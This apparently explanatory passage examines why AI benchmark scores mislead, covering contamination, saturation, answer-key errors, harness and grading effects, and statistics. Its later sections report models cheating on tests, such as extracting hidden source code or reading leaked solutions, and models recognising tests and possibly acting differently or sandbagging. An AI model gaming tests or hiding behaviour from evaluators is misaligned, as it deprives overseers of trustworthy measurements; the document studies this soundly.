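Hiding the items keeps them out of training data, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. *Schema* (2026), a study of a game-playing system, used only the 25 public games because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use. Using a hidden test also makes it less secret. The foundation tests commercial models over the internet, so the companies' computers receive the games, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games will leak. It keeps another 55 games for its competition, where entrants' programs run without an internet connection.

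Test makers can also keep replacing the questions. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can select problems newer than a model's training data. But changing the questions makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model does better this year than an older model did last year, the model may be stronger or the questions may be easier. And although the individual questions are new, programming contests have set similar problems for decades.

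A computer can generate unlimited puzzles and check the answers, so a test need not run out of new tasks. Chollet objects that anyone who works out the generating program has solved the whole test. Developers can also use a similar program to give a model unlimited practice, and he specifically wanted to prevent them from producing skill this way. He proposed a generator that keeps learning and invents tasks that are new and challenging for the system being tested but still solvable. It would need a source of fresh material, such as the real world, to keep its tasks from becoming repetitive.

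Unfamiliar games give more variety, but people have to invent them. The foundation's studio tested 414 candidate games and kept 135. The games also leave out much of what makes real problems hard. ARC Prize says the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, which is one reason it does not claim that Astra's score shows artificial general intelligence.

The answer to an unsolved research problem can't be in the training data because nobody knows it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this idea in FrontierMath Open Problems, a collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check. In its dispute about ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score partly because, it said, the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks.

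Success on an open problem is impressive, but we learn very little from failure, since every human expert has failed too and the problem may be beyond any current method. There is no human success rate to compare with, and once somebody publishes a solution, the problem is no longer open. Requiring answers that a computer can check also excludes many important questions. A new solution can also consist mostly of known steps. A model that combines two published techniques has done something new and useful, but it may have needed less generalisation than a player who works out an unfamiliar game from scratch.

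### Unseen items and unfamiliar tasks

A test maker can ensure that no model has seen a particular item by writing it after the model's release and keeping it private, or by choosing a problem that nobody has solved. But Chollet wanted tasks on which a model's experience would help as little as possible, and how much experience helps is a matter of degree, unlike whether a model has seen an item. His measure of difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and he accepts that nobody can learn from examples without making assumptions. If a task had nothing in common with what a test-taker already knew, the test-taker could solve it only by luck.

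People also bring prior knowledge to ARC-AGI-3. The foundation avoided numbers, letters and familiar pictures, but its players had presumably pressed keys to move things on a screen before, and they could guess that a game has levels and a way to win. A model that has practised on similar games starts with more of this kind of knowledge, perhaps much more.

Tasks also become less unfamiliar with time. ARC-AGI-3 was most unfamiliar to models whose developers had never seen the format. Astra came out about six months after the benchmark's release and more than a year after its first preview, so its developers could have known the format. Its 99.9% score is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind. To find out how it handles a new kind of task, evaluators would have to design an unpublished format that its developers did not know about and test it on that.

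## How well do people predict which benchmarks will stay hard?

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test models on games that none had practised for, yet within six months the best score in its standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7%. Scores on other hard benchmarks have risen almost as fast. Benchmark designers often say at launch how long they expect a test to stay hard, so we can compare their predictions with later scores.

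A benchmark usually stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that the top models score so close together, mostly near the maximum, that their scores no longer show which is better. *How to find the smartest AI* (2025) gives the example of a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 98.9% on it, so a near-perfect score from o3-pro, released nine months later, can show hardly any progress.

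### Expectations at launch

MMLU's creators wrote in 2020 that it was "likely to be an enduring and informative goalpost" (quoted in Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*). They estimated that experts would score about 90%. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models were above that level by January 2025. MMLU stayed hard for about four years, longer than the benchmarks that followed.

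In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original research-level problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that over 70 mathematicians helped develop it. The Fields medallist Terence Tao, commenting on the problems at the time, expected them to stay hard for AI for at least several years. In September 2025, GPT-5 had the highest score on FrontierMath, 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

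By then, Epoch had added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that AI might not solve some of them "for decades". The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In May 2026, the AI co-mathematician, a system built to help mathematicians with research, solved 23 of the 48 problems that Epoch had not published as samples. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

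These scores are not strictly comparable. Astra was tested on a June 2026 version, in which Epoch had corrected errors and kept 43 problems. When the stored answer is wrong, a correct response is marked wrong, so the corrections alone would have raised some scores. The AI co-mathematician had its own tools and no limit on computation, unlike most earlier systems tested. Still, the number of problems solved on the original set rose from two or three to 23 in ten months, which is a large improvement, and no problem in the corrected set remained unsolved for 15 months.

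Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on their own test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), by the end of 2025. HLE has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, on subjects from abstract mathematics to hummingbird tendons. The best model in the paper, o3-mini, scored only 13.4% on the questions without images. The best text-only score has since reached 61.4%, so even if models missed the predicted date, they passed 50% less than a year after it. Phan and colleagues based their prediction on how quickly models had gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks. That history may be a better guide than how hard the questions seem to an expert, although one reasonable guess can't establish this.

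The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for numerical predictions of future progress, which are easier to check. For LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming-contest problems, the forecast for 2026 was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. But the model was tested on only 15 problems and solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, so the forecast was probably too low, but we can't tell by how much. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

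These cases are a biased sample of predictions. People who build a hard test have a reason to call it hard, and badly wrong predictions get more attention than roughly correct ones.

### Choosing questions because models fail them

A low score at launch can also mislead, because many benchmark makers choose questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 items. We give it one attempt at each, discard the 500 or so that it solves, and publish the rest as a new benchmark. The model's first attempt scored zero on the published items, but a second attempt will score about 50%, because its chance of solving each item is still 50%. Somebody who compared the two scores would mistake the difference for rapid progress, even though the model hadn't changed.

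The size of this jump depends on how consistent the model is. If p is its chance of solving an item, the item survives the selection with probability 1 − p, and the expected score on a second run is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where both sums run over all the original items. The model in the table would score about 50% on each full set of 1,000 items, and would fail about 500 of them on the first attempt.

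| The model's chance of solving the items | Score of the first attempt on the items it failed | Expected score of a second attempt on those items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% on every item | 0% | 50% |
| 90% on half of them, 10% on the other half | 0% | 18% |
| 100% on half of them, 0% on the other half | 0% | 0% |

Keeping only the items that the model fails four times in a row reduces the jump in the second case from 18% to about 10%. It makes no difference in the first case, where every item is equally hard for the model and four failures in a row are just bad luck.

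HLE's organisers used this kind of selection, testing each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before contributors could submit it. They also tested text-only questions on two more OpenAI models. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, but they could submit a multiple-choice question that one model got right, since that model might have guessed. On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 4.1%, Gemini 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these correct answers to chance variation in the models' output, and warn against treating small increases near zero as progress.

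HLE is therefore closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Chance variation gave o1 at most 8 points, and some of those probably came from guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so blind guessing on them could add nearly 5 points. Unlike o1, the other three models ran at a setting that minimizes variation in their answers, which may have hidden some of the effect. Nearly all of the rise to 61.4% must have another cause, the most obvious being better models.

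The selection matters more when using the low scores to judge what models could do in early 2025. Phan and colleagues describe the scores as "partially by design". Their system logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer. Some of those attempts may have been repeats of the same question, but contributors evidently wrote many questions that the models could answer. o1's score of 8% on the questions that remained therefore doesn't mean that it could answer only 8% of the difficult questions an expert might ask.

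Choosing questions that current models do poorly on doesn't keep a benchmark hard for long. BIG-Bench Hard includes only tasks on which models did worse than the average human rater. According to Wolfe, top reasoning models had nearly perfect scores on it by early 2025, and researchers replaced every task with a harder one. MMLU-Pro used a milder filter, which removed 5,886 MMLU questions that at least five of eight models answered correctly.

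### Mistakes that look like difficulty

Selecting questions that models fail also increases the share of questions with a wrong answer in the answer key. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 30 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models solve 80% of the other 970. The filter removes those 776 solved questions and leaves 194. It also leaves all 30 faulty questions, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 3% to 13%.

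Human reviewers can remove such questions, but HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later invited reports of errors and recruited students to solve a sample. After the resulting corrections, they estimated that experts disagree with the stored answer on 15.4% of the public questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions have stored answers that are wrong or physically impossible.

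Disagreement doesn't always mean the stored answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues mention cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. But if a model could never match the stored answer on the disputed 15.4%, it could score at most about 85%. A score of 61.4% would then mean that it had solved about 73% of the other questions. HLE may therefore appear to stay hard partly because of errors in its answer key.

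The evidence for this is stronger in physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-examined six benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including ambiguous questions and wrong reference solutions, that made leading models look much weaker than they were. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of each benchmark at least once in four attempts. That measure is generous, since a user normally sees one attempt, and the paper recommends the average over the four as a better guide to reliability. The paper also reports many cases where the model had solved a question correctly but the reference solution was wrong, so the experts weren't simply removing questions the model couldn't solve.

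### Which benchmarks have lasted

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out what the saturated ones have in common. They took the best score on each benchmark, s<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth-best, s<sub>5</sub>, and calculated

S = exp(−((s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE)²)

where SE is the standard error of the gap, an estimate of how much it could vary by chance. S is 1 if there is no gap and close to 0 if the gap is much larger than chance would produce. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they treated n questions as if there were only √n when they calculated SE. With scores of 90% and 87% on 400 questions, S is 0.92.

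Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. Models had not necessarily mastered all 29, because S measures how close the top five models' scores are to each other, not how high they are. If all five models scored zero on a benchmark, its S would be 1. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for scores that cluster well below the ceiling, and they concede that stagnation is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

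In a combined analysis of the benchmarks' features, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend by itself was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, but this is partly because of the formula. If the same scores of 90% and 87% came from 10,000 questions instead of 400, SE would be smaller and S would fall to 0.64.

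Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and they conclude that expert curation helps a benchmark last. Their data show only a correlation, since benchmarks weren't randomly assigned to experts or crowdworkers. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so models had had more time to improve on them. Experts may also choose harder subjects, which would then explain the difference. Akhtar and colleagues name BIG-Bench Hard and ARC-AGI as expert-made benchmarks that remain unsaturated. But according to Wolfe, the best models are almost perfect on BIG-Bench Hard, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the public score lists they used are out of date.

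A study of 60 benchmarks found no sign that keeping the test data private makes a benchmark last longer. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, private benchmarks ought to last longer, so the result is evidence against that explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Suppose privacy halved the risk of saturation, from 50% to 25%. We would then expect one of the four to be saturated instead of two, and random variation could easily hide that difference.

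Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the AI co-mathematician's 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, because Epoch ran the test itself and the system's developers did not see the problems during it. OpenAI's scores need more caution. *Thinking Machines* reports that OpenAI financed FrontierMath and had access to nearly all the original problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Contamination can speed up saturation, but a benchmark can also become easy because models improve or because developers train them on similar problems.

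### Tests that look trivial

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a test they find easy will be easy for models. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, looks far harder than SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations. The experts who tested GPQA had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject and got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% with unrestricted use of the internet. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham calls GPQA clearly saturated, meaning that models can score near the top, but reports that on SimpleBench they had only come close to the average human baseline.

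But easy-looking tests haven't stayed hard longer than every expert exam. In the same month, the best result on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 48%, and scores on HLE are still some way below its ceiling. SimpleBench also came out about a year after GPQA, so models have had less time to improve on it.

ZeroBench consists of 100 questions about images. In one, the solver has to find a question written in the shape of a star among a mass of letters and then answer it. Its makers at the University of Cambridge wanted questions that a typical person would find fairly easy and the best models would find impossible, though this word search sounds laborious even for a person. *How to find the smartest AI* reports that no model had scored a single point as of June 2025. Because the makers were aiming for zero, that result shows that such questions exist but not how common they are.

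For a more ordinary test, Burnham and his colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the instruction manual, and asked which step each part first appears in. Top models were right about 40% of the time. Informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, although Epoch did not measure how accurately they do it.

### Is the old recipe spent?

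Burnham argues that such tasks now make better benchmarks than another set of hard exam questions. The traditional reasoning benchmark contains only text, has answers that are easy to mark, and sets tasks that human experts can do within several hours and still do better than models. Burnham calls this recipe obsolete, and says that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of its elements:

- It can add images or other material besides text.
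- It can set much longer tasks, such as a large software project or a long series of card games.
- It can ask for work that is hard to mark, and let people judge it as they judge each other's. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad did this when they marked solutions by AI.
- It can set tasks that no human expert has solved, or that have no best possible answer, such as making a program run faster.

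FrontierMath Tier 4 fits the old format, and its saturation four months later supports his view. HLE fits less well because it includes some images and many questions about obscure facts, though most of it is text with short answers. At 61.4%, HLE can still separate models, so the old format is much less useful for the strongest models but still has some use.

Burnham's confidence in the alternatives is also a prediction that they will stay hard. He describes all four directions as "far from saturated" and says that ARC-AGI and other game benchmarks arguably belong to the visual kind. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. He had already seen similar jumps, since Claude Mythos had just scored 80% on a test of keeping track of very long inputs, where earlier models had stayed below 40%. Tasks without a best possible answer look safer, because even a model that beats every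 human can still improve on them.

He doesn't think trick questions matter much in practice. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed his favourite one, from GSM8K, but he points out that people get it wrong too. He compares such failures, including the advice to walk to the car wash, to human cognitive biases that come from not thinking carefully. These failures seem to him to be getting harder to find. He suspects that a model that makes such a mistake during a larger task will usually correct it.

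This is plausible when the model can see the result of its mistake and try again. A robot that walked to the car wash would notice that the car wasn't there, and a program that doesn't run produces an error message. But Burnham offers no measurements, and a model that notices a problem may not act on it. Some of the models that Wu and colleagues tested on impossible errands pointed out the problem but still went along with the request. A person who asks a chat assistant for quick advice may also act on the first answer, so the model gets no chance to discover its mistake.

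## How much does a score depend on how the test is run and marked?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, on the same hidden games. Few gaps are that large, but every score depends on the prompt, the harness, the company whose computers run the model, the number of attempts allowed, and how the answers are marked. Headlines leave these details out. Epoch AI examined each of them to find out why two scores on the same benchmark are so hard to compare.

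### The prompt and the harness

Even a very simple benchmark can be run in different ways. Epoch compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions selected from GPQA, and found that each used a different prompt. The programs also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. One sets it to 0, so the model nearly always picks the most probable token, while the others use 0.5 or 1.0.

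Epoch ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch says that these differences were not statistically significant and that scores vary about as much when the settings stay the same. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the prompt mattered, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents the range as an effect of the settings. According to Epoch, prompts made more difference to older models, and the GPQA Diamond scores that developers now report for their own models match those from independent runs.

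The harness makes a much bigger difference when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness determines how the model reads files, edits code and runs programs. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The best published score rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, so a better harness could add more to a model's score than those six months of progress did.

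An awkward editing tool makes a programming test depend partly on skill with the tool, which is a reason to give each model the tools it works best with. However, evaluators who adjust the harness for each model may fit it to the test, and they can no longer tell whether a good score is due to the model or the harness. Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to find out what is currently possible.

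Problems with the computers a model works on can also affect its score. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because it could not get the rest to work. If a model scores 70% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%.

### The company that runs the model

Anyone can download an open model, but the large ones need expensive hardware, so evaluators often pay a company, called a provider, to run the model and answer requests over the internet. Epoch tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through two others.

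These figures are weak evidence of how well GLM-4.6 can answer science questions, because Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a provider returns nothing for half the questions, a model that would get 80% of them right scores 40%. Some providers rejected requests because they had received too many, and others returned empty answers or cut them off early. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers, did not send one provider the correct setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss scored the same there at all three levels.

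Epoch counted the failures as wrong to compare providers, but it normally removes such errors before publishing a model's score. It has made exceptions when it was in a hurry. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that when xAI's Grok 4 came out in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked these as incorrect. Grok 4 solved one problem, which gave it 2%. Solving all eight would have raised its score to 19%, but it had solved only one of the other 40, so the errors probably lowered its score only slightly, if at all. Errors on a sixth of the problems would have lowered a strong model's score far more.

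Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6 than with older models. Epoch notes that new models often have bugs that engineers fix over the following weeks, although people most want scores in the first few days. Scores can also depend on how the harness sends its requests. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer service simulation, through the company's own interface than through the standard one. MiniMax has an interest in that result, but a standard interface could plausibly leave out features a model relies on.

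### More attempts, more computing time

GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight different problems across the two runs, so it must have solved only four of them both times. Counting a problem as solved if either attempt succeeds raises the score to 17%.

A model with a chance p of solving a problem will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability

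1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 59% chance of at least one correct answer in four independent attempts, and 89% in ten. Counting the question as solved if any attempt is correct can be fair if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example because a computer can check the proof. It is misleading on a multiple-choice test, because somebody who guesses blindly among four options has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt but a 68% chance of being right at least once in four.

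Computing time also affects how well a model can do in a single attempt, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Dutch word puzzles. In November 2025, Epoch raised the token budget for each FrontierMath problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. It retested only some recent, strong models, so some older scores still reflect the smaller budget.

For problems that nobody has solved, the budget can be the most important number missing from a reported result. In 2026 several announcements credited AI with solving open problems in mathematics, often without saying how many problems it had attempted or what the attempts had cost. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They chose 68 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI systems $300 for each problem. GPT-6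 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The results might differ with another budget, but they include the failures and were obtained under a stated spending limit.

### How much of a score is luck?

Even a perfectly run test includes only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. If we treat GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, we can estimate how far a score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

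SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 198, the standard error is 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, ±5.6 points, so the model's accuracy on the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

Running the test again removes only part of the uncertainty in a score. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the questions in a large pool, never solves 10%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. On a test of 198 questions drawn from that pool, it scores 80% on average, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The even-chance questions typically make its score vary by 1.6 points between runs. Averaging many runs removes that variation but lowers the standard error only to 2.4 points, because the 198 questions may be easier or harder than the pool as a whole. A single run on four times as many questions would halve the standard error from 2.8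 to 1.4 points.

On smaller tests, chance can produce large gaps in scores. OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see (7 of 28) and 55% of those it couldn't (11 of 20). If leaked answers had helped the model, we would expect the opposite. The 30-point gap isn't statistically significant, though. If the two groups were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, according to an exact test.

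### Comparing two models item by item

Two models being compared usually answer the same questions, which makes it easier to detect a difference between them. In an invented example, model A gets 158 of 198 questions right and model B gets 148.

| | B right | B wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A right | 144 | 14 |
| A wrong | 4 | 36 |

Model A leads model B by 5.1 points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of that lead would be 4.2 points and the 95% interval ±8.2, so B could easily be the better model. But both models failed the same 36 questions. An unlucky selection of hard questions would lower both scores and leave the gap about the same.

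Only the 18 questions on which the models disagree show which is better. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, the standard error of the lead is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 14 and c = 4, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval shrinks to ±4.1 points, so A's lead is larger than chance would easily explain.

This helps more when the models make similar mistakes. With b = 34 and c = 24, the two scores would be the same as before, but the interval would be ±7.5, hardly narrower than with separate questions. Readers can't make this comparison from two published percentages alone, because it requires each model's result on each question.

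### Wrong answers in the key

Adding questions to a test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the scores if many of the stored answers are wrong. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the 350 problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

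An error of this kind can be tiny. One of the public sample problems was worded incorrectly, and several models had correctly answered the question as written. Epoch had also found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one in the grader and one in the problem itself. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the first problem, and it solved the second after Epoch corrected it. On a test of 48 problems, two more correct answers raise the score by 4 percentage points.

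If a share e of the items can't earn credit however good the answer is, and a model solves a share s of the rest, its score is

(1 − e) × s

If a fraction e of a test's problems cannot earn credit, the highest possible score is 1 − e, as with the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, or 38%. If none of those 19 could earn credit, the highest possible score on the original test was 62%. A model that could solve 90% of the sound problems would then have scored 56% and seemed much further from mastering the test than it was.

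The same calculation shows that the errors do not explain why Tier 4 looked so hard at its launch. The best score then was about 5%, which corresponds to only 8% of the sound problems. By May 2026, the AI co-mathematician had scored 48%, which could correspond to as many as 77% of the sound problems, or fewer if some faulty problems still gave credit for a correct solution. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version but that the models ranked similarly. A faulty key can therefore badly mislead people about how close models are to the top of a test while still showing fairly well which model is best.

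### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

Programming tasks rarely have a single correct answer, so benchmarks mark the model's code by running tests on it. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended after its audit of SWE-bench Verified, takes its tasks from changes that programmers made to real projects. The programmers wrote the tests to check their own solutions, and often discussed the requirements in messages that the model never sees.

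OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, which flagged 286 as suspicious. Software agents then examined these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed a view before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two figures.

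The faults fall into four groups:

- The tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need.
- The description leaves out something the tests require.
- The description points the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.

The first three faults lower scores and the last raises them. The engineers considered 249 of the 731 tasks broken, so a model that failed all of those could pass at most 482 tasks, or 66%. But the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed 587 tasks, so at least 105 of its passes were on tasks that the engineers considered broken.

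Tests that check too little can't explain all of these successes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of them, at least 36 of its successes were on tasks whose main fault should have made success harder. The model may have guessed the missing details from the style of the surrounding code, or remembered the original solution. In either case, dividing its score by the share of sound tasks would not give its true success rate, though that correction is reasonable when the fault is a wrong answer key.

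The engineers examined only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so there may be more faults among the other 445. Faults that raise scores seem especially easy to miss, since auditors have less reason to look at tasks that models pass.

### Language models as graders

When answers are free text, evaluators often have a second language model mark them, as in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. In tau-bench, a second model plays the customer, so its behaviour affects how hard the task is. Epoch says the choice of this second model can have a sizable effect on the score.

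Grading errors affect weak and strong models differently. If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers but also 10% of wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, while one that is right 30% of the time scores 35.5%. The weaker model gains because it gives more wrong answers, some of which the grader accepts. This shrinks the gap between the models from 50 points to 42.5, and adding more questions to the test would not correct it.

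Evaluators can estimate both error rates by having people mark a sample of the answers. The sample should cover the whole range of questions because Hardy found that models can mark badly even on questions that people find easy to mark.

### When a model cheats

Some models look for a way to pass a test without doing the task. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, but The Decoder reports that a developer found the project's complete history on the test computer, including later fixes, and that the model had read the solutions there. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models had copied solutions in the same way.

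METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle, provides the clearest example of how much a score can depend on how the test is run and marked. It records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

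In June 2026, METR (2026) reported detecting more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's standard harness than by any other public model it had tested. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it submitted intermediate versions of its work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

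| How METR treated the detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is how often Sol does the job as instructed. But we don't know whether Sol could have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly. If it could, 11.3 hours underestimates its ability. The figure also depends on how well METR detects cheating, because any cheating it missed counts as success.

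Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated removes all the data for several long tasks. METR learns most from those tasks about where a strong model begins to fail. Without them, little data constrains the curve at the long end, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be atypical, because Sol could cheat only where it found a weakness and may have been more likely to do so where an honest solution was difficult.

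The figure of over 270 hours counts finding the answer as doing the work. It is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for somebody barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

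METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Cheating is still evidence of some abilities. A model that breaks into a hidden test suite has a skill that matters to anyone worried about hacking. For someone who wants working software, the break-in is a sign that the model may deliver code that passes the tests without doing what they asked for. METR adds that the prompt and task wording can influence how often models cheat, so the same model might have cheated less under clearer instructions.

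### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test. During one experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate at which this happened rose from 2% to 20.6%. METR observed that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

Knowing that you are being tested matters more when the test measures conduct than when it measures a skill such as algebra. Most people drive carefully with an examiner in the car, so passing a driving test shows that somebody can keep to the speed limit but not that they usually will. Similarly, if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results won't show how it behaves with ordinary users. It might follow rules more strictly, or deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

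How much this distorts a score depends on how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure 7.9%. These errors are modest, but if it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1%, a tenth of the rate in ordinary cases.

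If a model recognises a test, that doesn't show that it acts differently. Evaluators can count only the cases in which the model shows some sign of recognising the test, usually in its written reasoning. A low rate could mean that it rarely recognises tests, or that it does so without showing it.

METR found Sol's visible misconduct partly reassuring because, if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR would be more worried by a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a conventional test before release can't rule out that possibility, since evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

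## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Evaluators can run a test correctly and still be wrong about what it measures. Suppose a team publishes a "reasoning benchmark" that asks models for the next number in each of 500 sequences, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 (the answer is 21, because each number is the sum of the two before it). A model that scores 90% is evidently good at continuing sequences. Whether the score also shows that the model is good at reasoning depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is something that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence.

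### Checking a reasoning benchmark

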